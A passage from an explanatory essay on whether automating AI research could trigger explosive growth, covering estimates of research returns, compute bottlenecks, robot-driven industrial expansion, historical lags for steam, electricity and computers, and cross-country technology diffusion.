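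Counting papers misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe a great deal to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that counting more outside research might raise *r*, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than the labs. But the estimates of *r* may also be too high, because some software improvements help only in very large training runs. The labs were adding computing power throughout the period, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that needed more chips.

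Ho and Whitfill's other method uses OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Each year, its spending on computation rose about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while training efficiency in language models improved about threefold. With a weight of two thirds on computation and one third on staff, *r* is about 0.96, just under the threshold.

A fixed stock of chips also makes a software explosion harder to sustain. Research needs chips for experiments as well as people or AIs to plan them, and the explosion would multiply only the planners. In the simplest formula for combining the two, holding chips fixed cuts *r* to a third of its value. Estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, so the loop dies down.

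This objection would be decisive if the two-thirds weight were reliable, but Ho and Whitfill derived it from a guess about how labs divide their research budgets. Researchers with few chips might also design better experiments or learn more from small ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Labs can already predict some large-scale results from very small training runs, but nobody knows how much they will eventually be able to predict this way.

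Even with a real bottleneck, software progress could speed up dramatically for a time. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which researchers and computing power are even harder to substitute for each other. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still make software progress about 30 times faster before the shortage of chips prevented any further speed-up. At that pace, a year of today's progress would take 12 days. The value of *r* describes whether acceleration can continue in the long run, so it doesn't necessarily reflect a temporary speed-up of this size.

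Adding researchers may also help less once there are very many of them. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell points out that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Standard growth models put no limit on how many researchers can work in parallel like this. A frontier training run can take three months or more, and a million researchers waiting for its result might learn little more than a thousand would. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, probably with some delay.

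More papers and staff records won't settle the question, because researchers and chips have increased together. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they improve the software.

### More researchers or more capable ones

The formula for *r* treats enough weak researchers as equal to a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) illustrates the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The formula implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

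Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research each chip can do on those tasks. Human researchers do the remaining tasks, which limits the total just as in the task model for the whole economy. If AI can do a share *b* of the tasks, even unlimited chips could raise a lab's research by a factor of at most

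$$\frac{1}{(1-b)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, the ceiling is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90%. But raising the ceiling doesn't add researchers. The same chips are spread over more tasks, so each task gets less computing time. Efficiency gains do increase the number of automated researchers, much as population growth increases the number of human ones.

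An explosion needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Tadepalli finds that AI has been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff at the labs has grown 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, so lowering it by 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion.

The same ratio for capability is 3.45. Tadepalli calculates it from tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. Since 2023 that length has doubled every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. If research tasks have the same spread of lengths as the longer tasks in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people.

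In simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, an explosion occurs 49% of the time. Tadepalli says this isn't a probability, because the inputs are too noisy and come from different periods. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is more robust, holding in 80% of the simulations. But the sources disagree most about efficiency. One estimate is that it rises about 9% a year, excluding gains that depend on large training runs, while another is that it more than triples each year.

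The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, and accounting for these was enough to push all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. It also assumes that people always do some of the research and counts better-than-human judgement only as an efficiency gain. Adding the experiments would make an explosion less likely, but allowing for full automation or superhuman judgement could make one more likely.

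### What the labs report

AI companies are quickly automating their research. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues. Anthropic weights each kind of task by the staff time spent on it, so the 26% is fairly close to the *b* in Tadepalli's model.

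OpenAI reports that practically every part of the company uses AI, and that agents that write and run code help train, evaluate and secure future models. But its GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues also warn that good test scores don't always make people more productive at work. They cite an estimate that the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the ability, with a substantial part of the drop due to better software. Cheaper AI could considerably expand the automated workforce, which fits Tadepalli's emphasis on efficiency.

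None of these figures measures whether AI progress as a whole is speeding up. Google reports that it uses AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, though the extent varies by task. A lab could do that and still advance at its old pace if the work left to people limited how fast it could go.

Developers also publish different statistics, which Tadepalli notes may not be the most important ones for forecasting an explosion. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports. Better estimates of *r*, for example, require knowing how companies divide research spending among staff, chips for experiments and chips that run automated researchers. Ho and Whitfill had to guess part of this split.

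Chan and colleagues describe recent progress as rapid but largely steady, which is about what we would expect from Tadepalli's model at this stage. If AI can do 26% of research work, even unlimited chips could raise the amount of research to only a little over twice the original. The actual increase is smaller because chips are scarce and some of the extra work only offsets the fact that new ideas are getting harder to find. If AI could do 90% of the work, the limit would be hundreds of times the original amount, so the lack of a clear acceleration in 2026 is weak evidence about what would happen after a few more years of automation.

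*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* provides a more direct threshold, "self-sustaining acceleration", which AI progress passes when it can speed up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues cite that work and conclude that AI's contribution to research has not reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

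### Adding better chips, and more of them

A lab whose software progress fell just short of the threshold might still pass it if AI improved chips as well. If each doubling of research effort made software 1.5 times as efficient and chips 1.4 times as fast, neither improvement alone would double the AI workforce, so neither loop could keep accelerating by itself. Together they would multiply the workforce by 2.1, slightly more than the doubling needed.

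*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model of this kind, in which progress in one research field makes research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research, which adds an economic loop to the technological one. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

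That result supports the view that breadth speeds up a takeoff, and suggests that even a little breadth may speed it up considerably. However, the model's accuracy depends on measures of how strongly the fields help each other, which are hard to obtain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still lists estimating the threshold with economic feedback as a task for future research.

AI already helps design chips, and a better design can raise the output of an existing factory. An AI lab would find it harder to make many more chips without the rest of the economy. It would need new factories, lithography machines, chemicals and power stations, most of them from companies in other countries. Some of these suppliers would have to expand too. If builders and technicians remained scarce, chip production could grow only slowly, however good the designs were.

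### How much human work is left in the supply chain

Following a payment for AI through the supply chain shows how much AI production depends on people. In the earlier example of a customer who pays 100 dollars, the AI company keeps 40, the cloud provider 30, the chip designer 20 and the chip factory 10. If these firms pay their workers 20, 6, 10 and 4 dollars, then 40 of the customer's 100 dollars go to human labour. Fully automating the AI company would cut this to 20 dollars. A complete count would also include the wages of the people who made the factory's machines and built the power stations.

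A low and falling share would suggest that AI production could expand without many more workers. Britain had a similar change around 1800, when coal replaced much of the energy that had come from farmland and forests. Population and capital grew quickly, but land rents stayed nearly flat, which suggests that land had stopped limiting economic growth.

No thorough estimate of this kind seems to exist for AI services as a whole. Stanford's Takeoff Tracker comes closest. It shows a flat or slightly falling capital share in electronics, which suggests that the industry is not yet moving towards production without people. Researchers could get a better estimate by measuring software development, chip design, chip production, data-centre construction and electricity separately.

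Even an accurate labour share could mislead, because it depends on wages as well as on how much work people do. A few AI researchers with very high salaries can raise it a lot, while a small group of irreplaceable technicians on ordinary pay may barely affect it, even though they could be the more serious bottleneck.

### Robots that make robots

In an industrial explosion, physical production accelerates as robots and factories build more robots and factories. The shortage of workers would be avoided by building robots to do the work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, asks how fast such an economy could grow if AI could do all human cognitive work and control robots well enough to do physical work too. He assumes no other new technology.

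Suppose an automated economy needs 70 dollars' worth of machines, robots and buildings for every 100 dollars of goods it makes in a year. It uses 50 dollars of those goods for materials, energy and replacing worn-out machines. If it spends the other 50 dollars on new capacity, it can grow at a rate of 50/70, or about 71%, a year, which doubles output in about a year. Today's economies couldn't do this because they would have nobody to staff so many new factories. They also consume about four fifths of what they produce.

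Binder does the full calculation with the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. The calculation uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow when all its industries have to supply each other. At that rate, the United States economy would double in about a year, or well under two years after allowing for construction time. If the economy reinvested half its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months.

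Robots make up a small part of the cost. A robot that costs 30,000 dollars and replaces labour that costs 30 dollars an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. Even if robots and their chips cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, growth would be only slightly slower.

Such an economy would not need every industry. Doctors, lawyers and babysitters, for example, could carry on as before. The economy could also start small. If it began at a thousandth of today's physical output and doubled every year, it would match that output after ten years. But it would still need mines, steelworks, power stations, machine-tool makers, chip factories and builders. A company or country that wanted to run it alone would need all of these industries itself, including those whose products it now imports.

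Binder thinks raw materials would not stop the growth. Mining is only about 1% of output, so higher costs there would matter little. Oil would run short after the economy had grown a few times over, and replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. If one task in 20 still needed people, workers from the other tasks could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. Binder expects robots to learn those last tasks by then, but this is a guess, and those tasks have proved the hardest to automate.

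Governments could also forbid it. Binder doubts that a ban would last, because any country that allowed the robots would soon become far richer and stronger than its neighbours. This seems right for a ban by one country, but a few countries that controlled the supply of advanced chips could probably delay everyone else for longer.

The calculation's main weakness is that it assumes machines can already do every necessary job. The tables show how fast factories could multiply from that point, but they contain no evidence about when it will come. They also describe an economy that already has the right mix of machines, while today's economy has few robots and not many of the tools needed to build them.

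*The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on the same process, predicts that it will begin after the intelligence explosion and be slower. AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. Building a robot also takes longer than copying a better program. In the first stage, AI would mostly direct human workers, and the gains would come from making their physical work more productive.

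Binder's own simulation of the changeover also starts with a broad boom. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, prices of physical goods would rise, and more people might work in factories for a while. Overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two.

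## General-purpose technologies and the delay before they raise growth

The robot economy in Binder's calculation starts with machines that can already do every job. But economies have taken decades to benefit much from a major new technology, even after it worked. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and for the next sixty years steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth. In 1900, nearly two decades after Thomas Edison began selling electricity, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories.

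Many economists think AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam and electricity. If AI spreads as slowly as those did, a takeoff that depends on most of the economy could be decades away, however capable the best models are. But AI might spread faster, because firms can install it as software and use it for some of the work of adopting it.

### How inventors and users wait for each other

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described three features of a general-purpose technology. Many industries use it, it keeps improving for a long time, and it makes those industries better at inventing things. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, quote Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's example of the electric motor, which cut factories' energy costs and also let engineers design better factories.

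The third feature creates a problem because motor makers and factory owners would each like the other to invest first. A better motor is worth more to firms that have redesigned their factories, and redesigning a factory is more profitable once good motors exist.

Suppose a motor company could develop a better motor for 30 million dollars. Ten industries could use it, but each would have to spend 5 million to redesign its factories. An industry with both the motor and the new factories gains 12 million, while either one alone is worth nothing. The company charges each industry 4 million. If all ten take part, the company makes 10 million and each industry makes 3 million. If only seven are willing to redesign their factories, the company would lose 2 million by developing the motor, so it doesn't. An industry that expects this won't redesign its factories either.

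Those seven industries would have gained 84 million in total, and the motor and the new factories would have cost only 65 million, so the motor was worth developing. But too much of the gain would have gone to the customers. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that general-purpose technologies tend to improve too little and too late. Use in more industries helps, because each additional industry makes the next improvement more profitable. A large early customer can also end the waiting, as the American military and space programme did for integrated circuits in the 1960s. AI developers are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so users now seem to be doing most of the waiting.

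In the model in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1994), each new technology prompts firms to invest in what they need to use it, while output grows slowly or even falls. Growth picks up only when enough of these investments are in place. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996), industries adopt the technology one after another. Each new adopter sets off another slowdown and recovery, and sustained growth comes at the end. Some later theories don't predict a slowdown.

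### Steam

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam added to British growth. It multiplies the growth of steam power per worker by the share of national income that steam engines earned, then adds the savings from better engines. Between 1850 and 1870, steam power per worker grew 5.2% a year and the engines' share of income was 1.2%, so additional engines contributed about 0.06 percentage points a year. Between 1760 and 1800, steam power per worker grew almost as fast, at 4.3% a year, but the engines' share of income was only 0.1%, so additional engines contributed less than 0.01 percentage points a year.

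The table shows how many percentage points steam added each year to growth in output per worker.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

By 1830 steam supplied 46% of Britain's power from engines, water and wind, about the same as water. But steam engines made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital. Even in 1870, mining and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any. Steam's contribution to growth peaked about a hundred years after Watt's invention (Crafts 2004).

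The delay was mostly due to the technology itself. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so for many users a water wheel remained cheaper. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines became economical for these mills only after the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s. The annual cost per horsepower fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

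Railways spread much faster. The Liverpool and Manchester line, the first major one, opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital invested in railways equalled 30% of a year's national output. Investors were building a new industry, so they didn't have to wait for owners to convert old factories.

Crafts doesn't estimate steam's indirect benefits, such as those of factories clustering in cities once they no longer needed a river for power. These benefits were probably larger after 1850, so including them would increase steam's total effect but not make it come sooner.

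### Electric motors in factories

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a central steel shaft running the length of the building, as the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains. Belts and smaller shafts carried the power to each machine. The first owners to adopt electricity often kept this system and replaced the steam engine with an electric motor.

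The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. According to David and Wright, factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so builders could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Managers could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them and shut down one department without stopping the rest.

The economist Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 article quoted by Pethokoukis (2023) in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Replacing a factory that still worked was unprofitable, even if a new one would have been better. Suppose a steam factory has running costs of 60 cents per product, while a new electric factory would have running costs of 45 cents, plus 25 cents to pay off the building. The steam factory's owner saves 10 cents per product by keeping it until it wears out. A newcomer chooses electricity because they have to pay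 for a building either way.

In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron (2025) found evidence in records of North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926 that established firms could not take full advantage of electricity because they had already invested in older technology.

Electricity supplied just over half of American factory power in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Factories' output per unit of labor and capital combined had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, but it grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries, so the improvement probably didn't come from a few lucky inventions.

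Other things changed at the same time. Electricity from regional power companies became much cheaper after about 1914. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade before, which gave firms more reason to save labour. Investment was also high, so firms were building new factories anyway. David and Wright attribute the boom to this combination, so the motor should get only part of the credit.

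The effect on the whole economy was also much smaller. Productivity rose by 76% in manufacturing over the decade, but only by 14% in farming and 22% (about 2% a year) in the private economy as a whole.

### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Crafts thinks the statistics were less puzzling than they seemed, because computers were still a small part of the economy. From 1974 to 1990, computers, software and telecommunications equipment earned 3.3% of income in American business. Steam engines and railways together earned the same share in Britain from 1850 to 1870.

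With that share, computing added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, compared with 0.38 for steam. American statisticians adjust heavily for improvements in computer quality, and this adjustment accounts for almost 0.2 points of the difference. The rest is probably because computers improved much faster than steam engines.

The share then rose to 5.3% in the early 1990s and 6.3% in 1996–2001, and computing's contribution rose to 0.87 and then 1.79 percentage points. Growth in output per hour rose from 1.54% a year in the first period to 2.43% in the second, so by this method computing accounts for the whole acceleration. The acceleration required new inventions as well as better chips. Pethokoukis lists the internet, the web and online commerce, and businesses also had to learn how to use them.

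The length of computing's delay depends on the starting date. Paul David counted from the first microprocessors, which gives about 25 years. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, count from the transistor in the late 1940s and get about 50. Crafts gives about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, so it is unclear whether delays are getting shorter. For AI, a 25-year delay would end in 2047 if counted from ChatGPT in 2022, but in 2037 if counted from AlexNet, the image-recognition program that transformed the field in 2012.

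### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may only reflect how statisticians measure output. Syverson (2026), in the Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity*, explains this with the productivity J-curve, an idea he developed with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock. To use a general-purpose technology well, firms have to retrain workers, redesign their processes and reorganise departments. These are investments, much like a new building, but the accounts usually treat them as ordinary expenses.

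Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of goods a year. For two years, ten of its employees stop making goods and reorganise the firm around AI. Sales fall to $9 million a year, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But the ten employees are producing a better organisation, and if that work is worth $1 million a year, the firm's true output hasn't fallen.

In the third year they return to their old jobs and sales rise to 10.5 million. Measured productivity jumps 17% from the year before, although sales are only 5% higher than at the start. Part of that 5% is a return on the two million dollars invested in the new organisation, an investment the statistics leave out. If it earns 10% a year, the true productivity gain is about 3%. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, a little like the letter J.

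For other technologies, Syverson and his co-authors found that productivity could be understated for well over a decade, and that the total error could exceed 10%. So weak productivity figures don't prove that AI is having little effect, but they don't show that a boom is coming either. A firm that wasted two years on a failed reorganisation would have the same dip, and its productivity would never rise above the old level.

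The J-curve could hide the early part of an ordinary boom but hardly a takeoff. Unmeasured investment has to rise by about 1% of output to lower measured growth by one percentage point in the same year. To hide a jump in growth from 3% to 20%, it would have to rise by about 17% of output in the first year and by at least that much again in the second.

### Whether AI is a general-purpose technology

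The OECD's *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (2025) finds that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, appears to have all three features of a general-purpose technology, although the evidence is still early. It also warns that productivity gains may not come immediately.

Baily and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, compares three kinds of invention. The light bulb made workers more productive as it spread, but stopped adding to growth once every workplace had one. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because it kept improving and led to other inventions. The microscope improved research, so it could speed up discoveries in many fields. Baily and colleagues find signs that AI is like both the dynamo and the microscope.

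The evidence that AI keeps improving is strong. Baily and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. Computing also became nearly 60 times cheaper between 2007 and 2024, by their figures for two similarly priced graphics chips. AI is leading to other inventions too, including coding agents, robot software and programs that handle medical paperwork.

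The evidence that AI is widespread is weaker, since many people who have tried it seldom use it. Baily and colleagues cite the Anthropic Economic Index, for which Handa and colleagues (2025) sorted millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude by work task. Nearly 88% of American employment was in occupations whose share of use was no more than roughly their share of employment. Programmers and scientists made up a far larger share of use than of employment. This looks a little like steam in 1870, which was used heavily in mines and cotton mills, although conversations with one company's chatbot may not represent AI use in general.

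Heavy use by scientists also fits the comparison with the microscope, but some of the other evidence for the comparison is weak. American patents related to AI had risen about 50% by 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. From 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter mentioned AI in connection with research when they spoke to investors. These mentions show interest in using AI for research but don't measure how many more discoveries the companies made.

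Even a general-purpose technology might only keep growth from slowing, as Jones suggests electricity and the internet may have done. Baily and colleagues point out that machine learning and other digital technologies have already contributed to the current growth trend, and their effect may be fading.

### What the productivity figures show

American output per hour grew nearly 3% a year during the computer boom of 1995 to 2004 and about 1.5% a year in the 2010s. Since the middle of 2022 it has grown about 2.2% a year. If that pace continued for ten years, income per person would be about 7% higher than at the 2010s rate.

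Syverson doubts that AI started the acceleration, because investment in AI was still small in 2022. More people were also changing jobs and starting businesses as the pandemic eased. AI could be contributing now, and Syverson thinks this becomes more plausible the longer growth stays at its faster pace.

Syverson also checked whether productivity growth has risen most in the industries that use AI most. On average it has, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail causes much of the uncertainty, because its productivity growth rose a lot even though few of its firms use AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong, but Syverson warns against dropping an industry just because it doesn't fit the pattern.

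Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, divides the growth of output per hour into its sources. More machines, software and other capital per worker contributed about 0.3 percentage points a year in the 2010s and about 0.9 points from 2023. Better-qualified workers contributed 0.2 points in the earlier period and 0.4 in the later one. The remainder, which reflects better technology and organisation, rose only modestly.

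That is roughly what we would expect early in the adoption of a general-purpose technology, when firms are buying equipment but have not yet reorganised. It could also mean that firms are buying too much equipment. Syverson finds that the acceleration also appears in broader measures of productivity, which is somewhat more encouraging.

Even a successful general-purpose technology might not cause a takeoff. According to Syverson, past booms of this kind added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. A similar boom would raise American productivity growth from the 1.5% of the 2010s to about 3%. Explosive growth of 30% a year would need something that steam and electricity didn't do, such as replacing human labour almost everywhere or greatly speeding up research.

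### How fast people and institutions can adopt AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took time to transform society. They argue that how fast a technology spreads depends on people and institutions, so faster progress in AI research would not necessarily change the economy faster. The AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid progress, quotes many of their examples in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

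A survey looked at about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most of the programs relied on decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because complicated models are hard to test for every situation where people might use them. A program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because engineers have to make each version safe before they can test it on more roads.

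Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The AI Futures Project replies that these examples come from the most cautious institutions, while the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it installs a sepsis program, but a doctor can just open a chatbot. In one study the group cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI fits easily into existing work because people can ask it for help the way a lawyer asks a paralegal.

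That kind of adoption is fast, but it may not change productivity much. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan is adding AI to an existing system, much as early factory owners did with electric motors. To get larger gains, a clinic might have to change who sees patients, who is legally responsible and how insurers pay.

Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about output, which depends mostly on slow adopters, and still miss the kind of takeoff that worries Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The project's argument depends mainly on what AI companies, governments and armed forces do, and AI companies can use their own models without waiting for slower adopters such as hospitals.

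Unlike electric motors, AI could also help with its own adoption. It can write the software that connects old systems, explain new procedures to employees and suggest how to reorganise a department. In the J-curve example, if AI did half of the reorganising, only five employees would have to leave their normal work, and the dip in sales would be half as large. However, clinical trials and negotiations with regulators and unions would still take time.

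New firms could avoid much of the reorganising. Baily and colleagues note that firms that were digital from the start were the main adopters of earlier AI, and expect them to lead again. Damron's evidence from North Carolina is consistent with this, because the manufacturers held back by old investments were established ones. If new firms took 5% of the old firms' remaining sales each year, they would have half the market after about 14 years. At 20% a year, it would take about three years. The faster rate seems more plausible in software or accounting than in hospitals or railways, where a newcomer needs buildings, licences and a lot of money.

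Several kinds of evidence could help settle the disagreement over the next few years.

| Evidence | Would favour slow diffusion | Would favour fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours that involve AI | Stay a small fraction, even as most people try it | Rise quickly towards the share of people who use it |
| New firms built around AI | Stay small outside software | Take many customers from old firms in other industries |
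| Healthcare, construction and other slow industries | Take many years to use AI that already works | Change their methods soon after the AI works |
| American productivity growth | Peaks at about 3% a year | Rises well above 3% and stays there |

Both sides expect the number of people who have tried AI to keep growing, so that number would be weak evidence for either. Productivity growth of 2.2% doesn't favor either side, because it could be the start of a boom like the one in the 1990s or an early stage of something much larger.

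### Ding on adoption and national power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies this history to competition between countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies increase a country's power mainly by raising productivity across its whole economy, which takes decades. The country that adopts such a technology most widely therefore gains the most, even if another country leads in inventing it. This differs from a common view that a country becomes powerful by inventing new technologies first and dominating the industries that make them.

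Around 1900, for example, Germany led the world in chemistry, but in Ding's account the United States pulled ahead economically because it spread machine tools and standardised parts through many industries. In the 1980s Japan dominated much of the market for memory chips and consumer electronics, but it didn't overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely. Ding attributes much of this to education. Adoption needs many competent engineers, and a country can have brilliant scientists but too few engineers.

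If Ding is right, having the best AI lab matters less than having many firms and workers who can use AI well. A country with no leading lab could still do well by renting models from abroad or running open-weight ones. This assumes that the leading country keeps selling access to its models, or that open-weight models are good enough.

The argument also assumes that a country can't quickly turn a lead in invention into power. German chemists couldn't use their discoveries to make their own research a hundred times faster. If an AI company could do this, its country might gain a decisive military advantage while firms elsewhere were still reorganising. Ding's historical cases can't rule this out, since none of them involved a technology that could improve itself.

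Countries that use AI heavily but develop no leading models offer a partial test of Ding's argument. The argument would look stronger if, over the next decade, their productivity grew as fast as that of the United States, after adjusting for how widely each country uses AI.

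## Adoption lags between countries

New technologies have usually taken decades to spread from the countries that invented them to the rest of the world. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

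If AI follows this pattern, a takeoff could be well under way in rich countries before most of the world's people take part. How far poorer countries fall behind would depend on how long the delay lasts and how fast rich countries grow in the meantime.

### Arrival and intensity of use

The adoption lag is the time between a technology's first use at the frontier and its first use elsewhere. Comin's studies measure the lag from the technology's invention instead, so even rich countries have lags. The lag is separate from intensity of use. Suppose two countries get their first telephones in 1900, and fifty years later one has a telephone in every home while the other has one in every post office. They have the same adoption lag but very different intensities of use.

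Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured how late countries started using 25 technologies and how much they went on to use them, across 139 countries. For each technology, they plotted use relative to the size of the economy over time, such as telephone lines per dollar of output. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, with much the same shape in every country. It sits further to the right if a country started later, and lower if the country uses less of the technology even after many years. They left out about a third of their estimates as implausible or too imprecise.

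The average lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 years for mechanical spindles to 6 for the internet. Lags shrank everywhere, and faster outside the West, but the gap in intensity of use widened with newer technologies. The average country used a technology 47% as intensively as Western countries did. By the estimated trend, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55% as intensively as the West, and one invented in 1980 only about 25% as intensively. The trend is loose, though, because the date of invention explains only about a tenth of the variation in intensity outside the West.

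### How incomes diverged

Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. To find out how much of this increase technology could explain, Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model in which frontier growth jumps from 0.2% to 2% a year with the Industrial Revolution.

In 1820 non-Western countries adopted technologies about 42 years later than Western ones. When the technological frontier grew at 0.2% a year, that lag put Western countries only 9% ahead. With 2% growth, the same lag puts them at 2.3 times the non-Western level. Faster growth could therefore have more than doubled the ratio of Western to non-Western incomes even if the lag had stayed the same.

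Comin and Mestieri ran the model with different assumptions about what changed after 1820:

| What changes, besides faster frontier growth | Widening of the income gap, 1820–2000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.1 times |
| Lags shrink | Almost none |
| Intensity gap grows | 3.5 times |
| Lags shrink and intensity gap grows | 2.95 times |
| Actual history | 3.9 times |

With both trends included, the model reproduces about three quarters of the actual widening of the income gap. Long lags account for about half of the model's nineteenth-century divergence. In the twentieth century, shorter lags would have brought incomes closer together again if the intensity gap had not grown.

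The model doesn't explain why poorer countries used technologies less. Missing roads, scarce credit and interest groups that oppose a new technology could all reduce its use, and some of these also make a country poor in other ways. So the simulations show that differences in technology use are large enough to explain most of the divergence, but they don't show that supplying more machines would have prevented it.

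### Mobile networks and chatbots

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) repeated the exercise with six more technologies: electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network. The average lag (41 years) and intensity (53%) hardly changed. But 4G networks reached the average country in the sample two years after launch, and 4G intensity in developing countries was 135% of that in advanced economies.

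That last figure is high partly because the data count everyone within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone. For personal computers, the intensity is only 50%. Still, mobile networks spread unusually fast. *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?*, from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, attributes this partly to cheap handsets and not having to wire every building.

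Chatbots reached other countries even faster. Fink and colleagues report that the United States had more than 70% of the traffic to generative AI at launch but only about 25% a month later, so the adoption lag was close to zero in many countries. But a chatbot on a phone needs little more than a network, while an automated farm or factory needs machines, electricity and people who can repair the machines. That kind of AI may spread more like tractors, which took 57 years to reach the average country in Comin and Mestieri's data.

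Older research found that lagging countries catch up in their use of a given technology. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito estimate that these gaps close by 4% a year on average, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. Gaps in how intensively countries use a technology can still grow from one technology to the next, because a new technology may open a larger gap before the previous gap has closed.

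### Why a fixed delay becomes a larger gap

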